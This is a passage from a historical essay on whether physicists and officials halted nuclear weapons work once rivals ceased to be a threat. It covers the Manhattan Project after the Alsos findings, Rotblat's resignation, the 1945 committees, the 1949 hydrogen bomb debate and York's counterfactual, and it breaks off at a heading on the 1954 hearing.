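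The proposer's standing also mattered. Szilard understood the danger earlier than anyone, but in 1939 he was a guest at Columbia with no job, so the French took his proposal less seriously. Breit took over much of the same plan and presented it as a member of the National Academy of Sciences.

The secrecy effort did not test whether the physicists would slow their own side down. Szilard wanted both secrecy and faster research, and he spent much of 1940 trying to get money for graphite. By November 1941 the American government had approved sixteen uranium projects worth about $300,000, and this work grew, under censorship, into the wartime bomb project.

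## The bomb project after Germany ceased to be a rival, 1944–1945

From 1942 the US Army ran the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb. Many of the physicists who had fled Europe feared that Germany was as much as two years ahead. When President Roosevelt agreed to a first study in 1939, he confirmed that the aim was "to see that the Nazis don't blow us up", according to the man who brought him the proposal. At the end of 1944 American investigators found that Germany had no bomb and no prospect of building one before the war ended. The American project continued for another eight months, until the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

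The case shows what people did when the rival they feared was no longer a threat, but it isn't a clean test, because the United States was still fighting Japan and nobody had specified what the bomb was for. Wellerstein (2016) points out in *FDR and the bomb* that Roosevelt approved full production in June 1942 on the strength of a report by his science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant. Bush and Conant described the plants in detail and predicted an explosion equal to several thousand tons of TNT, but they did not explain whether the government wanted a deterrent, a weapon to strike with or something to demonstrate. Germany's failure therefore did not violate any stated condition for continuing the project.

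### What the Alsos mission found

In late 1943, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, helped set up Alsos, a scientific intelligence unit that would follow the Allied armies and find out how far the Germans had got toward a bomb. Boris Pash, an army counterintelligence officer, commanded it. Its chief scientist from May 1944 was Samuel Goudsmit, a Dutch-born physicist who knew many of the German physicists personally. He knew nothing about the progress of the American bomb, so he had little to give away if the enemy caught him.

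Papers found in Strasbourg, where the Germans had installed several nuclear physicists at the university, showed that Germany was far from building a bomb. In a dissertation on American atomic intelligence, Houghton describes how Pash entered the city on 25 November 1944 and the next day found six German scientists hiding in a hospital, dressed as medical staff. They refused to talk, but they and their colleagues had left thousands of papers behind. Goudsmit arrived on 3 December and began to read them. The useful ones were mostly gossip and ordinary memos between colleagues. They showed that the Germans had not separated any significant amount of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that can fuel a bomb. In August 1944 the Germans had only recently started on a reactor, and they were still well short of the chain reaction that Fermi's team had achieved in Chicago in 1942. Goudsmit judged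 that they were about where the Americans had been in 1940, and HistoryNet quotes his remark on the "pitiful smallness of the whole enterprise".

Goudsmit and Pash drove to an Allied headquarters in eastern France to tell Bush about the finding in person, and Pash reported to Groves and General Eisenhower from there. Bush then saw Eisenhower's chief of staff, Walter Bedell Smith, who asked whether the army should attack sooner, even if that meant heavier casualties, to end the war before Germany had a bomb. Bush trusted the finding enough to reply that Eisenhower could take a couple more years if necessary.

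Groves was more guarded. In March 1945 he wrote to the head of army intelligence that the Strasbourg evidence tended to confirm that the Germans were behind. In April his officers found about 1,100 tons of uranium ore near Stassfurt. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alsos Mission* (2014) records that he told George Marshall, the Army Chief of Staff, only after this find that any possibility of a German bomb in this war seemed to have gone. A very cautious person could have kept worrying until April, but hardly after that.

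The mission continued after it had served its original purpose. Robert Furman, who ran Groves's foreign intelligence from day to day, had written in September that he would close down the mission's atomic work once it was clear that the Germans had made no progress. Goudsmit told his wife on 10 December that he might be home around Christmas. Instead, the mission got more staff and its own equipment in January, and spent much of the rest of the war keeping German ore, laboratories and physicists out of Soviet hands. In March, at Groves's request, 612 American bombers destroyed a plant at Oranienburg because it lay in the planned Soviet zone.

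### Rotblat's departure

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the British team at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, in early 1944. He had persuaded himself in 1939 that the Allies needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay, he recalled that his first shock came in March 1944, when Groves remarked over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was, of course, to subdue the Soviets, who were then doing much of the fighting against Germany. Rotblat also talked with Niels Bohr, who foresaw an arms race between East and West. The Americans were taking so long, even with all their resources, that a German bomb seemed less likely to him. When it became evident in late 1944 that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, he asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

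Before Joseph Rotblat left the project, security officers confronted him, through James Chadwick, the head of the British team, with a dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He easily disproved the accusation, but they still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. The agreed story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

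Rotblat wondered why others who had feared a German bomb did not leave too. The reason he heard most often was curiosity: they wanted to find out whether the calculations were right, and thought the debate about use should wait until after the test. Others accepted that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and put the debate off until peace came. A third group agreed that the project should have stopped, but feared for their careers. He thought that these three groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide. These are one man's impressions, from conversations before he resigned and long afterwards, so they are poor evidence of how common each motive was. Waiting for the test left little time for debate, because the first bomb was dropped on a city three weeks later.

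Historians have questioned parts of Rotblat's story. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports an argument by Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, that the British pushed Rotblat out. Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship, and Groves had admitted him only as an exception. In late 1944 Groves was quarrelling with the British over French scientists on their side of the project who wanted to visit Joliot-Curie in Paris. Joliot-Curie, who had turned down Szilard's secrecy plan in 1939, was now an open communist. Chadwick could simplify his own position by removing members who were not British. Rotblat had warned readers in 1985 that he was leaving out personal matters that were not unimportant. Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, calls the circumstances "far more complicated" than that account, though "no less noble". The abstract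 of *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) also mentions papers that contradict some of what Rotblat wrote.

Groves's remark probably influenced Rotblat less than the story suggests, since Rotblat stayed for another eight months. He told a contributor to The New York Review of Books that he decided to leave because of the Alsos finding, which Chadwick had passed on. The dates barely allow this, because Goudsmit reached the Strasbourg papers on 3 December, and the news, the resignation and the security inquiry would all have had to fit into three weeks. Rotblat may have relied more on his own estimate that the war in Europe would end before the bomb was ready, which he gave as his reason in another interview. If Brown is right, perhaps nobody left Los Alamos solely because Germany had no bomb.

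### What the committees of 1945 were for

The decision to build the bomb was separate from the decision to use it, which officials discussed several times. On 22 September 1944, Roosevelt asked Bush whether to use the bomb against the Japanese or only to threaten them with it after a full-scale test in the United States. Both options required a finished bomb. Bush replied that an empty threat would backfire and that the question deserved careful discussion, which they could put off for quite a time. Roosevelt agreed. He died in April 1945, and Wellerstein finds that neither he nor his successor, Harry Truman, ever had that discussion.

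Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, set up the Interim Committee in early May and chaired it, with George Harrison, an insurance executive, as his deputy. The other members were James Byrnes, as Truman's personal representative; Ralph Bard of the Navy Department; William Clayton of the State Department; and the scientific administrators Bush, Conant and Karl Compton. Stimson asked the committee for advice on wartime controls, public announcements, and the laws and institutions that atomic energy would need after the war. He did not ask for advice on whether to continue the project or on the use of the bomb.

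The committee still discussed using the bomb on 31 May, when Marshall, Groves and a panel of four scientists joined its meeting. Over lunch some of them briefly discussed demonstrating the bomb to the Japanese first, but objected that it might fail or that the Japanese might move prisoners of war into the area. That afternoon Stimson concluded that the United States could give no warning and should try to make a deep impression on as many people as possible. He said it should not concentrate on a civilian area, but accepted Conant's suggestion of a war plant closely surrounded by workers' houses. On 1 June, after hearing industrialists on how quickly the Soviet Union could build its own plants, the committee advised using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible, on such a target and without warning. Bard changed his mind and wrote on 27 June that Japan should get a few days' notice.

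Truman made the decisions, but he had little organised advice on the bomb other than the Interim Committee's. According to *Notes of the Interim Committee Meeting* (1945), four members met on 19 July, three days after the first test, and considered asking the scientists to study the future program of research and development.

Scientists at the University of Chicago had largely finished their part of the work and had more time to think about the consequences. On 11 June, a committee of seven under James Franck, a German refugee and Nobel laureate, completed a report on the social and political effects of atomic energy. Its members included Szilard and Glenn Seaborg, a discoverer of plutonium. No official had asked them to choose between courses of action. They argued that the Soviet Union could repeat the American work within a few years, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy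 the trust needed for international control. They recommended demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations. They wrote that fear of Germany had been the compelling reason for building the bomb so quickly, but they did not propose stopping. Historians doubt that Stimson ever read the report.

The question of a demonstration went instead to the Scientific Panel, the four scientists who had attended the 31 May meeting: Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton. On 16 June they reported that they could propose no technical demonstration likely to end the war, and saw no acceptable alternative to military use. They acknowledged that their colleagues disagreed, and claimed no special competence in political and military problems. Nobody had asked them whether Japan might surrender without a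 bomb or an invasion, or whether different surrender terms would help. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that they had known nothing about the military situation in Japan. He and Fermi gave different advice about the hydrogen bomb in 1949.

The panel's answer depended heavily on its standard, which was whether a demonstration was likely to end the war. A demonstration could have been worth trying without meeting that standard, because the United States could still have bombed a city afterwards. There were serious objections to trying one: the Americans had very few bombs, a public failure might have encouraged Japan to fight on, and more people would die with every week of delay. But the panel lacked the military knowledge needed to weigh these objections.

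Szilard then tried to reach the President directly. His petition of 17 July, signed by 70 people at the Chicago laboratory, asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibility. The signers wrote that the bomb had been a defence against Germany and that this danger was over. The petition went through official channels, and Groves's office held it until about 1 August, when Truman was still abroad. He apparently never saw it. Like Franck's committee, the signers objected to how the government might use the bomb, not to its production.

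### Why the work continued

Secrecy explains much of why the scientists kept working. Rotblat could not tell his colleagues why he was leaving. Stan Norris, a biographer of Groves, wrote in a comment on Wellerstein's article that Groves tried to limit news of the Strasbourg finding to keep the scientists working. But Bush, Groves and Stimson knew everything and went on, so secrecy cannot be the main reason the project as a whole continued.

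Momentum affected both groups. Robert Wilson, who led the group Rotblat worked in, said decades later that he could not understand why he had not walked away when Germany surrendered, except that the idea was not in the air. Officials also had to account for the money. Byrnes warned Roosevelt in March 1945 that spending was approaching two billion dollars and that Congress would investigate relentlessly if the project failed. Fear of having wasted money was a bad reason to continue, but the remaining cost was small. Groves had predicted in December 1944 that a bomb would be usable by early August, and most of the money had already been spent, so a few more months of spending were easy to justify if the bomb had any use at all.

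Japan had given the officials in charge another reason to continue the project well before the Alsos mission reached Strasbourg. Bush and Roosevelt discussed Japan as a possible target in June 1943, and on 18 September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that they might use a bomb against the Japanese "after mature consideration". In a memorandum of 23 April 1945, which IEER's *Always the Target* reproduces in part, Groves told Stimson that the target "was always expected to be Japan". "Always" is an overstatement, since Groves himself recalled that Roosevelt had asked him in December 1944 about using the bomb on Germany. *The Race for the Bomb*, from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, quotes Wellerstein's view that the change of enemy was gradual, as was the change from a deterrent to a first-strike weapon.

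Many of the scientists also thought continuing was right. A person could believe, without self-deception, that a bomb that shortened the war would save more people than it killed. Wilson remembered Oppenheimer also arguing, at a meeting at Los Alamos, that the world needed to know about the weapon before it settled the peace, and would not know if the scientists stopped. This was a reason to finish the bomb and reveal it, but hardly to drop it on a city without warning.

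The role of expected rivalry with the Soviet Union is harder to judge. It clearly mattered to Groves and his security staff. Groves's security chief, John Lansdale, wrote that from an intelligence standpoint they had regarded Russia as an enemy from the beginning, and Houghton shows how quickly Alsos turned against the Soviets. There is less evidence that this rivalry kept the scientists at work, and some, like Rotblat, found the idea shocking. But Japan's surrender in August 1945 removed the wartime reason as well, and the United States kept making bombs. According to Wellerstein, it had about ten by the summer of 1946, and it used two of them in tests at Bikini Atoll with Soviet observers present.

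## The hydrogen bomb decision, 1949–1950

In October 1949 the scientists who advised the United States government on atomic energy recommended against building the hydrogen bomb. Officials had asked for their view before any large effort began, and none of the eight advisers at the meeting supported such an effort. President Truman went ahead three months later. Unlike Szilard's circle in 1939 or Franck's committee in 1945, these advisers were a small group with an official role in deciding such questions. They and their opponents both wrote down their reasons.

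### The Super

The proposed hydrogen bomb, known in 1949 as the Super, would fuse light nuclei instead of splitting heavy ones. Its fuel would be deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that is cheap to separate from the ordinary kind. Deuterium fuses only at temperatures of hundreds of millions of degrees, so a fission bomb would have to ignite it. Designers also expected to need tritium, a heavier and much scarcer form of hydrogen that ignites more easily. Making tritium in a reactor uses up neutrons that could have made plutonium, so each Super would reduce the number of atomic bombs the country could make.

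Once the deuterium was burning, adding more of it would make a bigger explosion, with no limit except what an aircraft or ship could carry. The usual estimate was 100 to 1,000 times the energy of existing atomic bombs. The area destroyed grows more slowly than the energy, roughly as

area ∝ energy^(2/3)

so a bomb with a thousand times the energy would destroy about a hundred times the area.

*In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) shows that physicists had been thinking about a hydrogen bomb since 1942 and that many had changed their minds more than once. Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Arthur Compton, the four scientists who advised Stimson in 1945, recommended work on it that June and opposed it in September, after Hiroshima. Compton wrote that they would "prefer defeat in war" to a victory that depended on using it. After negotiations on international control of atomic energy failed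 at the end of 1946, Fermi argued for resuming the work and Oppenheimer uneasily went along. Progress was slow, and by Edward Teller's count, three senior physicists spent a combined total of about eleven months on the bomb from 1947 to 1949.

### The Soviet test and the campaign for the Super

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. An American aircraft picked up the debris over the North Pacific, and Truman announced the news on 23 September. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), the physicist Herbert York, first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, notes that most atomic scientists had predicted in 1945 that the Soviets would need four or five years to build a bomb. They tested one four years and six weeks after the first American test. But many officials had forgotten the estimate or never heard it, and even Los Alamos had been planning on a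 Soviet bomb in 1952. John Manley, the laboratory's associate director, told his colleagues that they knew almost nothing about Soviet work and should stop assuming any timetable for it.

Lewis Strauss was one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the American nuclear program. In a memorandum of 5 October 1949, he called for "a quantum jump" in work on the Super, the proposed hydrogen bomb, with an effort as large, if necessary, as the one that had produced the first atomic bomb. He took the memorandum to Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, and had it passed to Truman.

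At Berkeley, Lawrence and the physicist Luis Alvarez had the same idea independently. They told McMahon over lunch on 10 October that the Soviets might already be ahead, because the Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitza was a leading authority on light elements and because a country that could hardly match the Americans in ordinary atomic bombs had every incentive to try for a bigger weapon. Teller wrote to his colleagues at Los Alamos that if the Soviets demonstrated a Super first, "our situation will be hopeless".

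The competitive pressure therefore came from guesses about what a secretive rival would want to do. The guesses were partly right, since according to York both countries began high-priority programs at about the same time, in late 1949 and early 1950. But the Soviets were not ahead, and they tested their first bomb of the Super type three years after the Americans.

### The report of 30 October

The Commission's scientific advisers were the nine members of the General Advisory Committee, which Congress had created in 1946. Oppenheimer chaired it. The others were Fermi; Isidor Rabi; James Conant, the president of Harvard; Lee DuBridge, the president of Caltech; the metallurgist Cyril Smith; Hartley Rowe, an engineer; Oliver Buckley, the director of Bell Laboratories; and Glenn Seaborg. The commissioners had the formal authority, but on technical questions they had almost always followed the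 committee's advice.

Eight members of the committee met in Washington at the end of October. Seaborg, who was in Europe, had written to Oppenheimer that he deplored the prospect of a huge effort on the Super but could not conclude that the country should avoid one. The committee heard from diplomats, physicists and the military. General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told them that the weapon's chief value would be psychological.

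Several members changed their views within days. On 21 October Oppenheimer wrote to Conant that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon". On the Saturday of the meeting, Fermi thought the country had to explore the Super and could decide later whether to use it, and Rabi expected the government to go ahead. Conant was flatly opposed on moral grounds. By Sunday all eight were against an all-out effort. Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman, believed the committee might well have supported the Super without Conant, and Oppenheimer also credited Conant with changing his mind. Still, when the committee reviewed the recommendation five weeks later, nobody wanted to change it.

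In its report of 30 October, the General Advisory Committee (1949) first asked for more atomic weapons. It wanted studies of new plants to produce fissionable material, more work on atomic bombs for battlefield use, and a reactor to supply neutrons. It also strongly favored the booster, a fission bomb containing a little fusion fuel that makes the fission more efficient. The members were therefore willing to study fusion and enlarge the arsenal. They objected only to the hydrogen bomb, and proposed improved fission bombs as a substitute.

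They wrote that no member was willing to endorse developing the Super with high priority. They explained that only a full test could show whether a design worked, and that many tests might be necessary. But they thought an imaginative and concerted effort had "a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years". Critics later accused Oppenheimer of exaggerating the technical difficulties to stop the project. York replies that this estimate could hardly have been more positive, given what anyone knew in 1949. The Americans exploded such a device almost exactly three years after the estimate, though with a design that nobody had thought of in 1949.

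All eight members hoped that the world could avoid the Super, but they disagreed about what the United States should promise. Conant, Rowe, Smith, DuBridge, Buckley and Oppenheimer wanted an unqualified commitment not to build it. They argued that the weapon's only purpose was to devastate a vast area, so using it would mean deciding to kill a vast number of civilians. They warned that it might become "a weapon of genocide". They also worried that the radioactivity from a few such bombs could affect the whole globe, and that owning them would turn world opinion against the United States. They thought the country could set an example by abstaining and put some limit on the totality of war.

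The six also thought that American work on a Super would not deter the Soviets from trying to build one, and that if the Soviets used it, the United States could do comparable damage in return with its large stock of atomic bombs. They added that the Soviets were by no means certain to succeed within a decade, though the Soviets did so in six years.

Fermi and Rabi used stronger language than the majority, calling the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but they proposed a weaker commitment. They wanted the President to say that starting such a program was wrong and to invite other nations to join a solemn pledge not to develop weapons of this kind. They wrote that even without inspectors, the United States would very probably detect a test by another power, and it would still have its atomic bombs. Their proposed halt depended on the rival's agreement and came with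 a means of verification, which had just detected the Soviet atomic test.

Galison and Bernstein find gaps in both positions. Fermi and Rabi implied that the United States would need the Super if the Soviets built one, but did not explain why, when atomic bombs were adequate for retaliation. None of the eight explained why they had supported slow research on the weapon for almost three years and now opposed it. The majority's hope of influencing the Soviets by example was even weaker, since they gave no reason to expect Stalin to follow it.

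### The case for building it

Supporters of the Super could accept nearly everything the committee had written about the weapon's effects and still want to build it. Their central argument was that building it when the Soviets would have held back would waste some money and worsen the arms race, but holding back when the Soviets did not might leave the United States facing a hostile power with a weapon it could not match. The Joint Chiefs called that outcome "intolerable" and argued that American restraint would not prevent it. They estimated that developing one weapon and finding out whether it worked would cost 100 to 200 million dollars, which they thought the country could afford without much harm to other military programs.

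Supporters of the hydrogen bomb, or Super, did not think atomic bombs would make up for a Soviet monopoly on it. The chemist Harold Urey warned that the Soviets would probably use such a monopoly to deliver an ultimatum. A Super would also let a single aircraft that got through the defences destroy a city, even if its crew aimed badly. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the bomb would help deter war, be useful for retaliation if deterrence failed, and reassure Americans and their allies.

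Senator McMahon answered the moral argument in a letter to Truman. He compared the Hiroshima bomb with the conventional raids on Hamburg and Tokyo, which by his figures had killed more people, and asked how one Super that scorched 1,000 square miles differed from 143 fission bombs that did the same. He thought owning the weapon would do no moral harm if the United States offered to give it up in exchange for a fair and enforceable system of control. Renouncing it to set an example looked to him like appeasement. The Joint Chiefs argued that war itself was immoral and that whoever started it was to blame. Karl Compton, a physicist who had served on the Interim Committee, thought it foolish to forgo the weapon without inspection when the other side could not be trusted.

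Some scientists also thought it was better to know what was possible. In 1945, Norris Bradbury, who succeeded Oppenheimer at Los Alamos, had compared the work to studying cancer, because nobody wants the disease but people have to learn how bad it can be. Teller believed scientists should find out what could be built and let voters and their representatives decide whether to build it.

DuBridge, who would be President Nixon's science adviser when the United States gave up biological weapons, replied to the military case in December by comparing the Super with atomic bombs. A Super might destroy a hundred times the area that one atomic bomb did, but about thirty atomic bombs would do as well against any realistic target. The Super would use the fissionable material of four atomic bombs, and the reactor time spent on its tritium could have produced four more. It would therefore do the damage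 of thirty bombs with the resources for eight, a ratio of nearly four. After allowing for other costs, he estimated that the Super was two or three times cheaper per unit of area destroyed. He also pointed out that a ship could carry a Super into a port, and that the Soviet Union had far fewer important port cities than the United States.

These figures favor the Super only modestly, and they don't support the claim that it would transform American strength. The military could offer little to counter them. Robert LeBaron, the Pentagon's liaison to the Commission, admitted in November that analysts had not yet thought deeply about how they would use the weapon.

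McMahon's moral argument exposed a real difficulty, because the committee had called one weapon nearly genocidal while asking for many more of another that could do the same damage. DuBridge answered that if the country's moral position was already bad, it should not make it worse. He could have added that the scarcity of uranium and plutonium somewhat limited the destruction fission bombs could cause, whereas deuterium was plentiful. The two sides still disagreed about whether a Soviet monopoly of the Super would give Stalin any real power over a country with a large stock of atomic bombs. Nobody had evidence on that question, and the supporters' comparison of the two mistakes was persuasive to anyone who was unsure.

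### From the commissioners to the President

Lilienthal (1949) forwarded the five commissioners' advice to Truman on 9 November in the memorandum *Development of a “Super” Bomb*. He, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth recommended against developing the weapon "at this time". Smyth thought a decision not to build it would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. Gordon Dean and Strauss wanted to approach the Soviets first through secret diplomatic channels about controlling weapons of mass destruction, and to build the Super if this failed and the military agreed.

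Formally, nobody on the Commission advised Truman to start building before anyone had talked to Moscow. But Strauss wrote to him separately on 25 November, arguing that "a government of atheists" would not give up the weapon on moral grounds and that the United States had to be as completely armed as any possible enemy. McMahon and the Joint Chiefs also sent their cases directly to Truman. The committee's members had gone home. Rabi later regretted this and complained that the other side had broken the rules by lobbying.

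On 19 November Truman appointed three men to advise him: Lilienthal, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson and Secretary of State Dean Acheson. Johnson supported the Super and Lilienthal opposed it, so Acheson's view would decide the recommendation. The first meeting, on 22 December, went so badly that Acheson afterwards negotiated with the other two separately. He had talked to Oppenheimer and Conant, but could not understand how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. He also believed that military power strengthened diplomacy, and his opponents were already blaming him for the Communist victory in China.

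All of this was supposed to be secret. A senator had mentioned the Super on television on 1 November, and after the *Washington Post* reported the story on 18 November, Truman barred officials and scientific advisers from discussing it in public. The order silenced the people who knew most about the case against the weapon, but it did not stop newspaper columnists or members of Congress. By 19 January Truman had read the Joint Chiefs' latest paper and thought it made a lot of sense. He wanted a quick report from the three men before public discussion forced him to act. The Commission's majority was also breaking up. On 27 January Smyth hinted to McMahon's committee that he might now support the Super, and Pike no longer knew what he thought.

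The three men met for the second time on 31 January 1950. Acheson and Johnson agreed to recommend going ahead, at least as far as a test, and Lilienthal reluctantly joined them. Acheson had wanted to postpone the decision on producing the weapon, but gave this up when Johnson objected. The three then went to see Truman. McGeorge Bundy, later President Kennedy's national security adviser, described the meeting in The New York Review of Books in 1982. When Lilienthal began to explain his regrets, Truman cut him short and asked, "Can the Russians do it?" Everyone nodded, and Truman said that in that case there was no choice. The meeting lasted seven minutes, and he did not read the supporting analysis. The quotation comes from Acheson's assistant, who probably heard it from Acheson.

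Truman had made up his mind before the meeting, so its shortness matters less than the question he asked, which was whether the Soviets could build a Super. Both sides already agreed that they probably could. The committee had argued that the United States would be safe even if they did, but nobody discussed that argument at the meeting.

That day Truman announced that the Commission would "continue its work" on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. In a poll taken around the announcement, 73 per cent were in favor and 18 per cent against, but about half the respondents wanted to seek an agreement with the Soviets first. By March, 68 per cent wanted this, though most of them expected it to fail. Public opinion was therefore closer to Fermi and Rabi's position than Truman's decision was, but the public had learned of the choice too late to influence it.

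The day after his announcement, Truman learned that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had attended a conference on the Super at Los Alamos in 1946, had spied for the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer doubted that Fuchs could have told the Soviets anything useful about the hydrogen bomb, because the Americans had known so little. The news still strengthened the bomb's supporters, and on 10 March Truman secretly ordered preparations to produce it, although no one yet knew how to make it work.

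### The Teller–Ulam design

The design debated in 1949 turned out to be nearly hopeless. During 1950 Fermi and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam calculated that the burning deuterium would go out. Estimates of the tritium needed kept rising. In November Dean, by then the Commission's chairman, told McMahon's committee that building one hydrogen bomb might mean giving up as many as 100 or 150 fission bombs. Teller still wanted to continue, but he had no new idea.

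Early in 1951 Teller and Ulam found a new design for the hydrogen bomb. Earlier designs had used the fission bomb to heat the fusion fuel. In the new one, X-rays from the fission bomb carried its energy to the fuel and compressed the fuel to a very high density, which made it much easier to burn. They described the idea in a secret report on 9 March, and by 4 April Teller had worked out a new type of bomb on paper. In May the "George" test showed that a fission explosion could start a fusion reaction, though not yet in a usable weapon. By Teller's own account, Oppenheimer warmly supported the new approach at a conference in Princeton in June.

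Opposition among the scientists had already weakened after war broke out in Korea in June 1950. Hans Bethe, a leading theorist who had called the weapon morally wrong, then agreed to advise on it, hoping to find that it was impossible. But Galison and Bernstein treat the new design as the turning point for most of the scientists. Once the bomb looked practical, Bethe assumed that the Soviets could build it too and joined the effort, as he had always said he might. Fermi and Rabi also worked on it. Oppenheimer said in 1954 that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead, and argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded.

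This is a strange reason for the committee's members to change their minds. They had rejected the Super in 1949 while believing that it would probably work, and the new design was no less destructive. But doubts about cost and feasibility had made the weapon easier to oppose. As long as it might be an expensive failure, people with moral objections had allies who simply preferred atomic bombs, and they could hope that the Soviets would fail too. After 1951 they had to defend giving up a weapon that would work, in the middle of a war, after the President had ordered it.

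### The proposal to postpone the first test

In the spring of 1952 Acheson set up a panel to advise on disarmament. The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) list Oppenheimer, Vannevar Bush, Allen Dulles of the CIA, Joseph Johnson and John Dickey. Bundy was the panel's secretary. The Commission had scheduled Mike, the first full test of the new design, for that autumn. The panel wanted to postpone it and seek an agreement with the Soviets to ban all such tests. Nobody could develop a hydrogen bomb without testing it, so a test ban would be enough to prevent its development. The panel thought the two countries were more likely to agree on a ban before the first explosion than after it.

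This proposal for a pause was more practical than the committee's 1949 advice. It would have let research continue, postponed one event, and relied on detection that each country could carry out from outside the other's territory. It found no support in Washington. Acheson and the military wanted the weapon, and Smyth, who had voted against it three years earlier, was working out how to use the test for psychological effect.

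Truman himself tried to delay Mike until just after the presidential election, to keep it out of the campaign. The Commission's advisers concluded that even a short postponement would be too wasteful, and Mike went off on schedule on 1 November, three days before the vote.

### Could the United States have afforded to wait?

In 1975, after the government had released almost all of the 1949 report, York asked what would have happened if Truman had accepted it. He began with the tests that took place:

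| Date | Country | Test | Yield | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | Mike | 10 megatons | First Teller–Ulam device, too big to use as a weapon |
| November 1952 | United States | King | 500 kilotons | Fission only |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | Joe 4 | A few hundred kilotons | Partly fusion, but not a superbomb |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | Bravo | 15 megatons | Superbomb that an aircraft could carry |
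| November 1955 | Soviet Union | First Soviet superbomb | A few megatons | Probably similar to the Teller–Ulam design |

A kiloton is the energy released by a thousand tons of TNT, and a megaton is the energy released by a million tons. Bravo was about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

York assumed that the United States gave up the Super, that the Soviets ignored its example, and that the Americans followed the rest of the committee's advice by improving their fission bombs. The United States would then have had King, which Bethe had originally proposed as a substitute for the Super, by November 1952. When the Soviets tested Joe 4 in August 1953, they would have caught up with the largest American bomb but not passed it.

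The Americans would have seen from the fallout that the Soviet bomb was partly thermonuclear, and York thought they would have begun a crash program at once. If that program had taken as long as the real one did after Truman's orders of early 1950, they would have tested a device like Mike in April 1956. York expected the test sooner, perhaps as early as September 1955, because they would have had better computers, results from the booster tests and several more years of theory.

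In what York called the worst plausible case, the Soviets would still have tested their superbomb in November 1955. The United States would then have been between two months ahead and five months behind, instead of three years ahead. York argued that this difference would not have been dangerous. Building a large stock of weapons after a first test takes a long time, the Americans could produce them faster, and they had plenty of fission bombs in the meantime. He thought the Soviets would more likely have tested theirs later, in 1957 or 1958, because in reality the Mike test had shown them that a better design existed, and its fallout may have given them clues about it.

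The timing of a discovery is the weakest part of this calculation. Bethe wrote in 1952 that the Teller–Ulam idea had come from a series of accidents and that nobody could have predicted when it would come. Teller thought that it followed naturally from earlier work and would have come sooner with more effort. If Bethe was right, a crash program begun in 1953 might have taken much longer than York supposed. The Soviets' success in 1955 suggests that a determined program would find the idea eventually, but they may have learned from the American Mike test. The delay could therefore have been longer than in York's worst plausible case. But the United States would still have had its atomic bombs during another year or two of delay, so his conclusion holds even if his dates are fairly far off.

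York's argument does not depend on Soviet restraint, so the main testimony against the committee's hopes does not undermine it. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken an American halt for a trick or a sign of weakness and continued work on the bomb. Sakharov knew the Soviet program from the inside, and Bundy also found no evidence of Soviet hesitation, so the majority's hope of restraining Stalin by example was almost certainly mistaken.

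A halt could still have gained time. In York's best case, the main ideas would have come late enough to be dealt with by Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who were both more interested in arms control than Truman and Stalin had been. He gave this much less than an even chance, but thought the possible benefit was worth a small risk.

Bundy accepted York's technical argument, but he thought that if Truman had renounced the weapon and the Soviets had then seemed to get it first, no president could have avoided very heavy political damage. He judged that Truman had chosen correctly between his two options, but that the government had missed a third, which was to offer the Soviets a ban on thermonuclear tests large enough for other countries to detect. The ban would have allowed theoretical work and required no inspectors, and each side would have known if the other broke it. Fermi and Rabi had come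 close to proposing this in October 1949, but nobody asked them to develop the idea. Oppenheimer understood it, but he warned a State Department official that the government would not agree in time on any plan less strict than its existing demands for international control.

Bundy slightly overstates the case when he writes that nobody presented such a choice to Truman. The commissioners' memorandum reported that two advisers wanted to make the renunciation conditional on a Soviet pledge, stated that the United States should be able to detect the first Soviet test, and included Dean's plan for secret talks. It therefore contained all the elements of the choice, but nobody combined them into a single proposal or argued for one.

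An offer would also have done the United States little harm. The Americans were not ready for even a preliminary fusion test until May 1951, so they could have spent a year negotiating without delaying the Super. The negotiators would have had to decide whether a ban covered the booster, which also used fusion and which the committee wanted to test. The chance of success was probably small while Stalin lived. If Sakharov was right about him, the Soviets would probably have refused, or signed and prepared to test anyway. Truman could then have gone ahead, and polls suggest the public would have supported him.

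### The hearing of 1954

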